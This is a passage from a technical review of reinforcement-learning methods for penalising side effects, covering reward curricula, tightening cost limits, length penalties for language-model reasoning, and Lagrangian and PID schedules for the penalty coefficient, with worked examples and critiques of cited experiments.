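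Freitag and colleagues also describe successful policies that deteriorated in the second phase, and list this as an open problem. In the cartpole swing-up runs with TD3, agents temporarily unlearned the task some time after the switch. The researchers think these lapses are not specific to the warm start. But they don't explain the soft actor-critic result at weight 1.0, where all four runs ended at nearly the same low score.

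### A truck curriculum that put the task last

The truck study that Freitag and colleagues cite as evidence against reward curricula is Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani's *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It appeared in a journal in 2025 and shares an author with both versions of the Chalmers study.

Pathare and colleagues trained a simulated 40-tonne truck with PPO to drive 2,200 metres along a motorway among 15 cars. The truck chose its speed, following distance and lane. The reward used real costs in euros:

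- 0.50 per kilowatt-hour of electricity
- 50 per hour for the driver
- 1,000 for a collision, a near-collision or leaving the road
- 2.78 in revenue for reaching the destination

The truck trained for 700,000 steps on the safety penalties and driver cost, for 500,000 more with the energy cost added, and for a final 500,000 with the revenue added. Other trucks trained on the full reward for all 1,700,000 steps. The table shows averages over five trained trucks per method. In the right-hand columns, the researchers divided the driver and energy costs at each step by the distance covered.

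| Stage just completed | Arrived | Speed (m/s) | Arrived, costs per metre | Speed, costs per metre (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and driver cost | 44.80% | 11.38 | 57.45% | 12.27 |
| Energy cost added | 10.35% | 3.80 | 49.15% | 10.38 |
| Revenue added | 7.15% | 2.99 | 73.50% | 14.18 |
| No stages, full reward throughout | 2.50% | 2.14 | 73.25% | 14.42 |

This curriculum reverses the order of a warm start. It begins with penalties and adds the reward for completing the task last. The driver cost gives the truck some reason to hurry in the first stage, but the energy cost removes it. With their discount factor of 0.99 we can compare a truck that cruises at 22 m/s and arrives after 100 seconds with one that stands still until time runs out after 500. Leaving out crashes and the energy needed to accelerate, the discounted returns in euros are:

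| Stage | Cruise | Stand still |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and driver cost | −0.88 | −1.38 |
| Energy cost added | −1.47 | −1.38 |
| Revenue added | −0.44 | −1.38 |

In the middle stage, standing still is the better policy under the discounted objective, because the discount factor shrinks the later driver costs that a quick arrival would avoid. The truck therefore spends half a million steps learning to slow down. For a real operator, driving would be cheaper, since the whole trip costs 2.31 euros at speed, while the driver alone costs 6.94 euros for 500 seconds.

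The revenue then comes too late to help. At one second per step, a truck must average about 4.4 m/s to arrive within the limit, and after the middle stage the average was 3.8. Most trucks never collected the revenue, so they could not learn from it. The researchers had also been reducing PPO's bonus for randomness during training, which made a chance discovery less likely. The trucks remained inactive, a habit they had learned because the penalty came before the task.

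Training on the full reward throughout also failed, so the order of the stages is only part of the explanation. The later journal version, Pathare's *Tactical decision making for autonomous trucks*, points to the penalties of 1,000 euros, which are far larger than the revenue of 2.78 euros. In the last table, cruising is worth 0.94 euros more than standing still. An extra crash risk of about 0.16% halfway along the road cancels that gain, and an agent early in training cannot drive that safely.

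Yet a better policy than crawling was available. The slow trucks still crashed or left the road in 6 to 10% of episodes. The researchers also trained a truck with the safety penalties multiplied by 0.1 and the revenue by 20, which made the penalties 200 times smaller relative to the revenue. This truck drove at 18 m/s, arrived in 99.2% of episodes and crashed or left the road in only 0.8%. It would probably also score much better under the original reward, though the published results don't include its near-collisions. For this task, the relative size of the terms mattered far more than the order in which they were introduced.

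Dividing the costs by distance also solved most of the problem, because a truck that barely moves then has a very high cost per metre. Inaction was no longer attractive, and trucks trained with and without stages did equally well. This agrees with the Chalmers results, where the warm start made little difference on tasks that agents could learn under the full reward.

A fair test of a warm start for the truck would train it on the revenue for arriving first and add the energy cost last. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, used roughly this order to train a simulated electric car with PPO, holding the energy term at zero until the last of five phases. Adding the energy reward and a preview of the road ahead closed 76% of the gap in energy performance between the learned controller and one that plans with a model of the car. It also reduced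 the average sideways error from 0.459 to 0.314 metres. Because the comparison changes both the car's observations and its reward, it can't show how much the late start of the energy term contributed.

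## Tightening the limit instead of raising the coefficient

Like the feedback schedule described earlier, constrained reinforcement learning starts from an acceptable amount of damage instead of a chosen λ. It looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit b:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b.

A designer can start with a loose limit on the cost C and tighten it during training until it reaches its final value, just as they might raise a penalty coefficient. C can be side effects, time spent in a dangerous area, or anything else the designer can measure.

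### How a falling limit relates to a rising coefficient

The agent in the earlier example has two ways of doing a job. The clumsy route succeeds nine times in ten and causes four units of side effects, and the careful route succeeds eight times in ten and causes half a unit. Each limit on side effects corresponds to a penalty coefficient, called a Lagrange multiplier, which equals the rate at which the best possible return grows as the limit loosens.

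| Limit b | Best policy | Return | Corresponding λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Always clumsy | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | Clumsy in 43% of episodes, otherwise careful | 0.84 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | Always careful | 0.80 | 0.029 to 1.6 |
| 0.25 | Careful in half of the episodes, otherwise inaction | 0.40 | 1.6 |

A tighter limit never corresponds to a smaller λ, but λ can rise suddenly even when the limit falls steadily. When the limit is between 4 and 0.5, the agent can meet it by switching to the careful route, which reduces its return only slightly. Below 0.5, the agent has to do less work, and λ jumps from 0.029 to 1.6.

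An agent that already meets a limit gains nothing by reducing its side effects further, whereas a penalty rewards every further reduction. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so at b = 2 the agent can still be clumsy in 43% of them. No constant λ makes that mixture the single best policy, because at any λ slightly above 0.029 the agent does better by being careful every time.

A strict limit also restricts how often the agent can practice. If the agent has learned just the clumsy route, a limit of 0.5 lets it attempt the job in only one episode out of eight. This is a reason to start with a looser limit.

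### Constraints that apply only at deployment

*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) considers agents that must respect a limit once they are in use but can exceed it while they learn. One example is a rescue worker who can survive only three minutes in freezing water but can train in warmer water with a 15-minute limit. The agent trains for at most B episodes under a loose limit b₀, and its final policy must satisfy a stricter limit b*.

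The cost-limit curriculum (CLiC) works with existing constrained algorithms and changes only the limit. Its static versions lower the limit along a fixed curve. Halfway through training, 38% of the gap between the starting limit, b₀, and the target limit, b*, remains on the exponential curve, 50% on the linear one and 71% on the cosine one.

The dynamic version waits until the agent's average reward and cost have each changed by no more than 10% between two successive windows of episodes. If the agent then meets the current limit, the algorithm lowers the limit to slightly below the agent's measured cost. If the agent's cost is still above the limit, the algorithm adds noise to the policy to increase exploration.

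Shperberg and colleagues tested the curricula with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to satisfy the limit at every update, and PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts its own penalty coefficient. The first test was a small grid where the agent needed to cross at least five river tiles to reach its goal and was allowed to enter at most five. When this limit applied from the beginning of training, agents trained with either algorithm learned to stay at the starting position. Agents trained with any of the static curricula learned to cross.

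The larger experiment used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with dangerous areas and objects. A wheeled robot had to reach a place, press a button or push a box, in the versions with the most hazards. Training lasted 10 million steps, with the full limit applied for the last 500,000. The control runs also lasted 10 million steps, but with the full limit throughout. The table shows how much more return the curricula produced than the control runs, as a range across the three tasks, with five random seeds per task.

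| Curriculum | Gain over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain over CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Dynamic | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The largest percentage gains partly reflect the control agents' low returns, but the curricula did better than the controls on every task. The PPO-Lagrangian agents also ended within the limit, so their extra return did not come from exceeding it. CPO often exceeded the limit with or without a curriculum.

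These agents had millions of steps to learn risky behaviour, and the ones trained with PPO-Lagrangian gave up enough of it to meet the final limit. In a second river grid, the agent could enter only one river tile, and the permitted route led around the water. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both found this route when trained under the strict limit from the start, but with any of the static curricula, both ended with a policy that broke the limit.

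This is a clear case of habit persistence. While the limit was loose, the agents could learn to go through the water, and they did not find the detour when the limit tightened. The dynamic curriculum succeeded with both algorithms, probably because of the added noise, though waiting for the agent to settle before each change may also have helped. The grid is a toy example, but its agent faces the same difficulty as a SafeLife agent that has to find a new building site, because it must replace its route instead of improving it.

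### A limit that follows the agent's performance

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, apply the limit to each attempt instead of to the average. An attempt earns its reward only if its total cost is within the limit. With a limit of 2, the clumsy route in the table above would never earn a reward.

A strict limit is hard to learn from because an untrained agent may never earn a reward. Tzannetos and colleagues therefore choose the limit from the agent's recent attempts at the same task. They consider only limits under which those attempts would still have earned an average reward of at least β, which they set to 0.5, and pick the one closest to the final limit.

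Suppose the algorithm has stored ten attempts, and the seven successful ones had costs of 20, 30, 45, 60, 80, 90 and 120. Five successes out of ten are enough, so the next limit is 80, the fifth-lowest of these costs. The limit falls as the agent finds solutions with lower costs. If the agent's performance drops, the same calculation can raise the limit again, which the simple competence-based schedule for λ couldn't do. If there are fewer than five successes, the limit is the highest cost among them.

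Tzannetos and colleagues write that an agent with no successes gets the loosest limit, but their formula gives it the strictest, because every limit then satisfies the condition. An implementation should handle this case separately, since an agent that hasn't yet succeeded needs the loose limit most.

They prove that their approach can save a great deal of training in a simple environment. An agent walks down a binary tree of depth H, choosing left or right at each level, and only the leftmost of the 2^H end points meets the final limit. A random agent needs 2^H attempts on average to reach it once. The curriculum instead starts with a limit that the left half of the end points satisfy, so the agent quickly learns to turn left at the top. The next limit admits the left quarter, and so on. If the agent may err with probability ε at each level, step t needs

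Kₜ = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²(1 − ε)^(t−1))

attempts, where δ is the accepted chance of failure at that step. With ε = 2/(H + 1), the total grows like H³.

With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,750 attempts at depth 12, compared with 4,096 for the random search. At depth 20, the figures are about 12,400 and one million. However, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because at depth 12 an agent that turns left with probability 1 − 2/13 at every level reaches the permitted end point only 13% of the time. It would need more training, but it would now succeed often enough to learn from its successes.

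The proof also assumes that costs increase from left to right, so that the lower-cost paths share their early turns with the permitted one. Some trees can't be rearranged to fit this assumption, although Tzannetos and colleagues claim that any tree can. Suppose the left branch ends in costs of 0 and 0.9 and the right branch in costs of 0.1 and 0.2. At a limit of 0.2, the right branch always earns the reward and the left branch earns it half the time, so the agent learns to go right. When the limit falls to 0, the only acceptable path is on the left. The same problem may have affected the agents in the second river grid.

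Tzannetos and colleagues tested their rule on a tree of depth 12 and on grids in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. One version of the grid had 100 combinations of start and goal. Over ten runs, the rule outperformed training under the final limit from the start, training with no limit, and drawing limits at random. It worked with β anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and results were similar when they replaced their main algorithm with PPO. The exponential curve from CLiC did well when every task had the same limit, but its results depended on how long the decay lasted.

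### Shorter reasoning in language models

Tzannetos and colleagues also used their rule to shorten the answers of language models. These models often solve a maths problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The cost here is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model writes. This is only an analogue of a side-effect penalty, because a long answer wastes time and computing power but damages nothing around the model.

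They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and MetaMath-Llemma-7B, on SVAMP and GSM8K, two collections of school maths problems. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and within the limit. The final limit was 10% of the original answer's length for Qwen, and for MetaMath it was 20% on SVAMP and 35% on GSM8K. The table shows the share of test answers that were correct and within the final limit at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

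| Training | Qwen, SVAMP | MetaMath, SVAMP | Qwen, GSM8K | MetaMath, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced limit | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| One self-paced limit for all questions | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Constant length penalty | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Exponential tightening | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Final limit from the start | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No limit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

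Training with the final limit from the start failed in three of the four cases because the models wrote almost no correct answers short enough to earn a reward. A SafeLife agent under a heavy penalty, by contrast, receives plenty of feedback, but that feedback favours inaction.

The constant length penalty came within 5 to 10 percentage points of the self-paced limit, even though it applied from the first step. It also did better on GSM8K with Qwen halfway through training, at 0.52 against 0.43. This penalty reduces the reward only for long correct answers, so a short wrong answer, the equivalent of inaction, gains nothing. That probably explains why starting it early did so little harm.

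On SVAMP, Qwen's average answer on one laptop fell from 138 tokens to 3, and the time per answer from 7.5 seconds to 0.6. One model that had explained a 30% discount in full sentences eventually wrote only "100*.7=70". Accuracy after tightening the limit was 74%, compared with 77% before training and 61% when the final limit applied from the start. Training without any limit raised accuracy to 91%, so the loss from such short answers was closer to 17 points than to the 3-point drop from before training.

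### Length penalties that start late

Developers of larger models have delayed length penalties too. In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a language model, the Kimi Team describes a penalty that compares several answers to the same problem. For each answer it calculates

ℓ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest).

A correct answer receives ℓ, which ranges from 0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives ℓ if ℓ is negative and 0 otherwise. The team multiplies this number by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

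In preliminary experiments, the team found that the penalty could slow early training, so they trained without it at first and then applied it at a constant strength. They call this a gradual warm-up, but it is a warm start followed by a jump. The formula suggests a reason for the slowdown. If all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, so the model learns to write less about problems it can't yet solve.

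*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tests timing more directly. The researchers applied reinforcement learning with the same length penalty to two versions of a model, one taken after 5,000 steps of pre-training on next-token prediction of example solutions and the other after 50,000. The later version became accurate and brief, while the earlier one failed because it had not yet learned to solve problems with medium-length answers. The extra steps were pre-training rather than reinforcement learning without a penalty, but the result fits the argument for a warm start.

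The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that length penalties often make accuracy collapse early in training, as answers become shorter. It describes a competence-based alternative, which applies the penalty only to the questions that the model answers correctly most often and rewards accuracy alone on the rest. The model can then learn to be brief on easy questions while it is still learning to solve hard ones.

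*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) starts with a negative coefficient, which rewards longer answers, and later raises it above zero. According to the paper, any constant positive penalty makes the highest-reward answer shorter than the length at which accuracy peaks. This is correct, but it is equally true of the positive coefficient at the end of the schedule, so it doesn't justify using a schedule. For side effects, a negative coefficient would reward the agent for causing damage.

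A strict limit from the start can also work if training avoids uninformative questions. In *DLER* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and at first almost half of the questions produced no reward, mainly because every answer was too long. The researchers discarded those questions, along with the ones on which every answer earned a reward, and drew new ones until the batch was full. The model quickly shortened its answers and later lengthened them again to use the available space. This is the reverse of a tightening curriculum, and the method needs some questions that the model can already answer briefly.

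### Harm during training

A penalty that starts late has an obvious cost, because the agent can do its damage while the penalty is still weak. Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, object that researchers often exempt part or all of training from safety requirements. Their own measure covers the whole of training and adds up the excess over the limit:

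regret = Σₖ max(0, Cₖ − b),

where Cₖ is the expected cost of the policy in episode k. A cautious episode can't compensate for a harmful one. With a limit of 5, expected costs of 0 and 10 average out to exactly the limit but produce a regret of 5.

Toonen and Simão keep the limit at 5 throughout and instead start the agent in a simple version of the task, adding more of the hazards later. In the adaptive version, the agent moves on only after enough successful rounds of training with an acceptable cost. They report less regret with little loss of task performance. For a household robot, this would mean practising in an empty room before entering a furnished one, with the penalty at full strength in both.

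In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) reverse the usual schedule with Simmer, a method that starts with a strict limit and gradually loosens it. They had noticed that agents often cause a burst of harm early in training and that the burst is smaller under a lower limit. They also let the agent observe how much of its budget remains, so it can act more carefully when little is left.

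The Safety Gym experiments compared a limit that rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 with a constant limit of 25. Both groups used an algorithm that adjusts λ automatically. The cost columns show the average cost per 100 steps over all of training, and the return columns show performance at the end.

| Task | Cost, constant limit | Cost, rising limit | Return, constant limit | Return, rising limit |
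|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 2.51 | 1.77 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| Point robot, button | 2.56 | 1.83 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Point robot, push | 2.28 | 1.77 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Car robot, goal | 2.55 | 1.78 | 27.5 | 24.0 |
| Car robot, button | 2.55 | 1.81 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Car robot, push | 2.01 | 1.44 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

Costs during training fell by 22 to 30%. This is roughly what one would expect if the agents incurred as much cost as the limit allowed. If each stage lasted equally long, the average limit was 17.5, 30% below 25. More surprisingly, the strict start did little damage to the final return. Only the car's goal task showed a noticeable loss, and the results there varied between runs.

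This seems to contradict Shperberg and colleagues, whose agents did much better after a loose start. But Sootla and colleagues assume the agent can solve the task even under the first limit, and they used versions of the tasks with fewer hazards. A strict start is much less attractive when the agent can't make progress without exceeding the limit. Simmer doesn't prevent all early harm either. Sootla and colleagues call an initial burst of violations inevitable for an agent that has to learn what is dangerous by trial and error.

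A late penalty is usually defended on the grounds that side effects do no harm during training. Shperberg and colleagues restrict their proposal to cases with a safe training period or an accurate simulator. The language models meet this condition easily because nobody has to read the long drafts, and the simulated robots meet it because a simulated fall causes no damage.

The defence fails when the agent has to learn on real equipment or among real people, but the designer can still estimate the damage in advance. Shperberg and colleagues show that with CPO and a linear curriculum, the total expected cost over B episodes is at most B(b₀ + b*)/2 plus an error term for each update. If the limit falls from 100 to 20 over 1,000 episodes, the first term is 60,000, compared with 20,000 under the strict limit throughout. The designer can choose b₀ to keep this total acceptable. But the error terms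 may be large, and limiting the total is little help if a single accident is irreversible.

Even when a simulator is available, it can also leave out the things the agent might damage. In a simulated dining room that contains only dirt and the robot, the robot can practise cleaning but can't learn to avoid a vase. For the late penalty to be useful, the designer has to simulate things that are irrelevant to the task, including how they break, and these are hard to list in advance. The agent may also keep learning after deployment, and if each new job begins with another warm start, it will act under weak penalties in the real world.

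The defence also depends on agents unlearning the harmful behaviour before they leave the simulator. In the second river grid, the agents still broke the limit when training ended. A test under the final limit would have caught this before deployment because the environment counted every river tile, but such a test can't catch damage that nobody thought to measure.

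## Coefficients that respond to measured side effects

A method that starts from a limit must convert that limit into a training signal. PPO-Lagrangian, used in several of the experiments above, does this by adjusting λ after each round of training. It is a feedback schedule, and its update rule can be derived from the constrained problem in a few steps.

### From a limit to an update rule

Let J_R be the policy's expected return on the task and J_C its expected cost. The designer wants the highest J_R for which J_C ≤ b. The Lagrangian puts both into one number:

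L = J_R − λ(J_C − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The problem can be treated as a game in which the agent picks a policy to make L large and an opponent then picks λ to make L small. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L as low as it likes by raising λ. If the policy stays below the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L = J_R. The agent therefore does best with the policy that solves the original problem.

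In training, both sides move in small steps. The agent improves its policy on the reward R − λC, since the remaining term, λb, is the same for every policy. The slope of L with respect to λ is b − J_C, so a step of size η that lowers L gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − b)).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price that rises while the agent is over budget and can fall once it is safely under.

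Suppose the limit is 25, the usual value on Safety Gym, with η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0. The agent's average costs in four successive rounds are 60, 45, 30 and 20.

| Round | Cost | Excess over the limit | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | +0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | +0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | +0.05 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20 | −5 | −0.05 | 0.55 |

The penalty was lightest when the agent did the most damage, and it was still near its peak after the cost had fallen below the limit. This happens because λ is η times the sum of all past excesses. If the cost stayed at 20, λ would need another eleven rounds to return to zero.

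The rule can also raise λ by any amount after a very harmful round, but it can lower λ by at most ηb per round because the cost can't go below zero. That maximum decrease is 0.25 with a limit of 25 and 0.01 with a limit of 1. With a limit of 0, λ can never fall. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports Safety Gym experiments with a limit of 0, in which Lagrangian methods failed to earn a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training, but a coefficient that can only rise might have had the same effect.

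### A warm start that nobody scheduled

With λ starting at 0, the agent first trains on the task alone and then faces a penalty that grows with its excess cost. This is a short warm start followed by a ramp, but their lengths depend on η and on how much damage the agent does instead of being set directly. An untrained robot that barely moves stays below the limit, so λ remains at 0 until the robot becomes active. An untrained robot that knocks everything over gets a heavy penalty before it has learned anything, which is the opposite of what a competence-based schedule would do.

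*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) shows the pattern in a controller that had to follow the demand for power while keeping temperatures within limits. Early in training, it followed demand closely and broke the limits. As the coefficients grew, it began to stay within the limits and followed demand when feasible. The researchers also trained controllers with constant coefficients between 0.1 and 0.5. Those with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.5, close to the learned values, broke the limits more often and by larger amounts than the controller whose coefficients had started low.

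If early practice without a penalty had left a lasting habit, we would expect the late-penalised controller to break the limits more often than the others at a similar final coefficient, or to need a larger coefficient to do as well. It did neither, which is useful evidence against a lasting habit. However, the penalty concerned how the controller ran its own plant, so any habit may have been easy to correct, as with the robots.

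Suppose λ starts high, at 2, and the untrained agent stops attempting the task because attempts have a negative return. Its cost is then zero, so λ falls by 0.25 per round and reaches zero after eight rounds. With a cost limit of 1 instead of 25, λ takes 200 rounds to reach zero. The agent avoids the task throughout, and a PPO agent may have stopped exploring by the end. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which describes a successor to Safety Gym, warns that a high initial λ makes exploration safer but may impede the task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies.

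### Reward constrained policy optimisation

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, combined this update rule with actor-critic learning. Their method, RCPO, trains the policy and the critic on R − λC and adjusts λ more slowly, using the cost of whole episodes. They argued for adapting λ because a constant penalty that suits a trained agent may overwhelm the task reward early in training, when the agent's return is still low, and trap the agent in a local optimum. Turner and colleagues later made a similar argument for a ramp.

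"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, RCPO, with PPO on six simulated robots, which had to move forward with an average motor torque below 25%. Training lasted a million steps, and the penalty coefficient λ started at 0. The table shows the final reward, with the torque in brackets.

| Robot | No penalty | Constant λ = 0.1 | Constant λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 (30.4%) | 17 (32.8%) | 12 (2.4%) | 73 (24.0%) |
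| Walker | 3,364 (24.6%) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) | 592 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) | 1,139 (26.0%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | 1,152 (28.5%) | 119 (30.5%) | 606 (24.3%) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,990 (37.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |

The half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, gives the strongest evidence for RCPO. A constant coefficient of 0.1 stopped the robot from making any progress, whereas RCPO kept half of the unpenalised reward and finished with torque only slightly above the limit. Because the torque was still too high, λ was probably still rising when training ended. The step size was 0.0000005, so λ effectively ramped up slowly throughout the run and would have reached only about 0.06 even with an update at every training step.

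RCPO did badly on the walker. Without a penalty, the walker already met the limit and earned almost six times as much reward as it did with RCPO. With RCPO, the ant ended ten percentage points below the limit and earned less than it did without a penalty, which looks like the overshoot in the worked example.

The constants were also weak baselines. Besides the two in the table, Tessler and colleagues tried only 0.00001, which left the half-cheetah's torque at 40.8%. A constant between 0.00001 and 0.1 might have done as well as RCPO.

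The ICLR blog post *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* repeated the half-cheetah experiment and also got a robot that walked within the limit. With a constant λ of 10 or 100, the robot applied no torque. The coefficients had to be much larger than in the original experiment, and λ had to change faster than the policy. The post suggests that PPO's restriction on policy changes weakened the effect of the penalty. The update rule in the published code is worth checking before reuse, because it subtracts a variable called `constraint_lambda` where the formula has the limit.

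Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit, provided that λ changes much more slowly than the policy and that training on the penalty alone would always lead to a policy within the limit. Their example of such a policy is for a robot to apply no torque. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent will eventually meet the limit, but not that it will do anything useful. Because λ changes slowly, the agent may also exceed the limit for a long time before the penalty takes full effect.

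In a smaller experiment, a rover crossed a grid of rocks, and λ, the penalty for a crash, started at 0.6 to save training time. This did not make the rover abandon the crossing, probably because each step reduced its reward by 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever gives a return of −1, which is worse than crashing at once.

### Damping the swings

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym and tested several constrained algorithms on it, including PPO-Lagrangian. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports that the simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed CPO in that comparison. But when Stooke and colleagues ran the plain Lagrangian update themselves, the cost overshot the limit or oscillated around it in most Safety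 Gym tasks.

A simplified model shows why. Let e be the excess cost, and suppose that the cost falls at a rate proportional to how far λ is above some value λₛ at which the cost would hold steady. Then

e′ = −k(λ − λₛ) and λ′ = ηe, so e″ = −kηe.

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The excess oscillates around zero indefinitely, and λ peaks when the cost falls back to the limit. Real training has some damping, which Stooke and colleagues include in a fuller version of this analysis.

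Control engineers know the plain rule as integral control, because it responds to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues added two terms to make a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P(C − b) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, C − C_prev)).

Here I is the running sum of excesses, which can't go below zero, and C_prev is the previous cost. The proportional term responds to the current excess. In the spring model it adds −kK_P·e′ to the right-hand side, which acts as friction. With K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0, the four costs in the first example give λ = 1.05, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45. The coefficient now falls along with the cost. It also starts three times as high, so the accidental warm start ends after one measurement.

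The derivative term can raise λ while the cost is rising but still below the limit. If the cost goes from 10 to 20 and the running sum is zero, the plain rule leaves λ at zero. Adding proportional and derivative terms with K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0.05 raises λ to 0.4.

Rapid changes in λ could disrupt learning, so Stooke and colleagues took two precautions. They trained separate critics for reward and cost, which remain valid when λ changes. They also divided the combined objective by 1 + λ, which gives the cost a weight of u = λ/(1 + λ) and the reward a weight of 1 − u. This is the same mixture that Freitag and colleagues use with w.

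The experiments used simulated robots, from a simple point robot to a four-legged one with twelve joints. In a button-pressing task, the proportional term damped the swings in cost at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The researchers tried many values of K_I on a harder navigation task with a limit of 50. Without the proportional term, only a large K_I removed the swings, and it reduced the final return. Adding the term kept the cost steady and the return high over a wide range of settings. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. The researchers also summed the excess cost over training, which Toonen and Simão later called regret. The proportional term reduced this sum in all four tasks they compared, except at the largest values of K_I.

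A large K_I lowered the return because λ swung between extremes from one update to the next, so in some rounds the agent learned almost nothing about the task. *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that a high learning rate for λ causes oscillation, whereas a high rate steadied the cost in Stooke and colleagues' runs. The swings in λ probably explain this apparent disagreement.

When the limit is tight and the untrained agent is very unsafe, the running sum grows quickly and then takes a long time to shrink. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces it with a weighted average that gives older excesses less weight. This prevents the build-up, but once training settles, the average equals the current excess, so λ can stay above zero only if the agent remains slightly over the limit.

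More recent methods also try to make λ respond faster or more precisely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that plain and PID updates still oscillate and lag. Their controller estimates and compensates for disturbances, and they report up to 74% fewer violations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network that gives each state its own coefficient, so the penalty can be large near a hazard and small elsewhere.

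Some oscillation may be unavoidable. In the earlier example with a clumsy and a careful route, the better route changes from clumsy to careful at λ = 0.029. With a side-effect limit of 2, a feedback rule would keep λ close to 0.029 while the agent switched between the clumsy route, with four units of side effects, and the careful one, with half a unit. The average side effects over training could meet the limit even if the agent exceeded it about 43% of the time.

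### Comparison with a tuned constant

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) examined whether adjusting λ during training would still help if a designer already knew the right value. Using PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they first trained agents with 25 constant coefficients between 0.1 and 10. From the results, they picked a constant for each of two limits per task and compared it with the plain update and a PID update. Each agent trained for 35 million steps, with ten random seeds per setting.

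They report average returns and costs for the 16 combinations of task and limit. The table shows how often each method's average cost was within the limit, and how often it had the highest return among the methods within the limit.

| Method | Within the limit | Highest return within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned constant | 9 of 16 | 2 |
| Plain update | 12 of 16 | 7 |
| PID update | 9 of 16 | 6 |

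In the remaining case, every method exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that their ranking can change with the limit, even within one task.

The constant performed surprisingly poorly, but it wasn't very well tuned. The researchers read it off a smoothed curve, and small errors in λ can have large effects. On one navigation task, the constant produced a cost of only 4.75 against a limit of 25. A finer search might have found a better constant, but the original search already took 250 training runs per task. A feedback rule needs no such search, which is a good reason to use it even if it only matches the best constant.

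The ant robot with a limit of 25 is an extreme case. With a constant coefficient, its average return was −2,602, and the standard deviation between runs was 6,697. With the PID update, it earned 3,332 and stayed within the limit. At least some of the constant-coefficient runs failed badly, perhaps because the penalty was too heavy for an agent that couldn't yet walk.

These results don't test warm starts, however, because the adjustable coefficients started at 1, where the researchers' scaling gives reward and cost equal influence on the policy. The researchers also tried only one PID setting, with a proportional gain of 0.0001. Stooke and colleagues had used 0.1 in one of their experiments on a similar task. With the smaller gain, an excess of 17 adds only 0.0017 to λ, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well proportional control can work.

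The averages also don't show that some runs exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that a particular agent is more likely to comply.

### Setting λ while the agent acts

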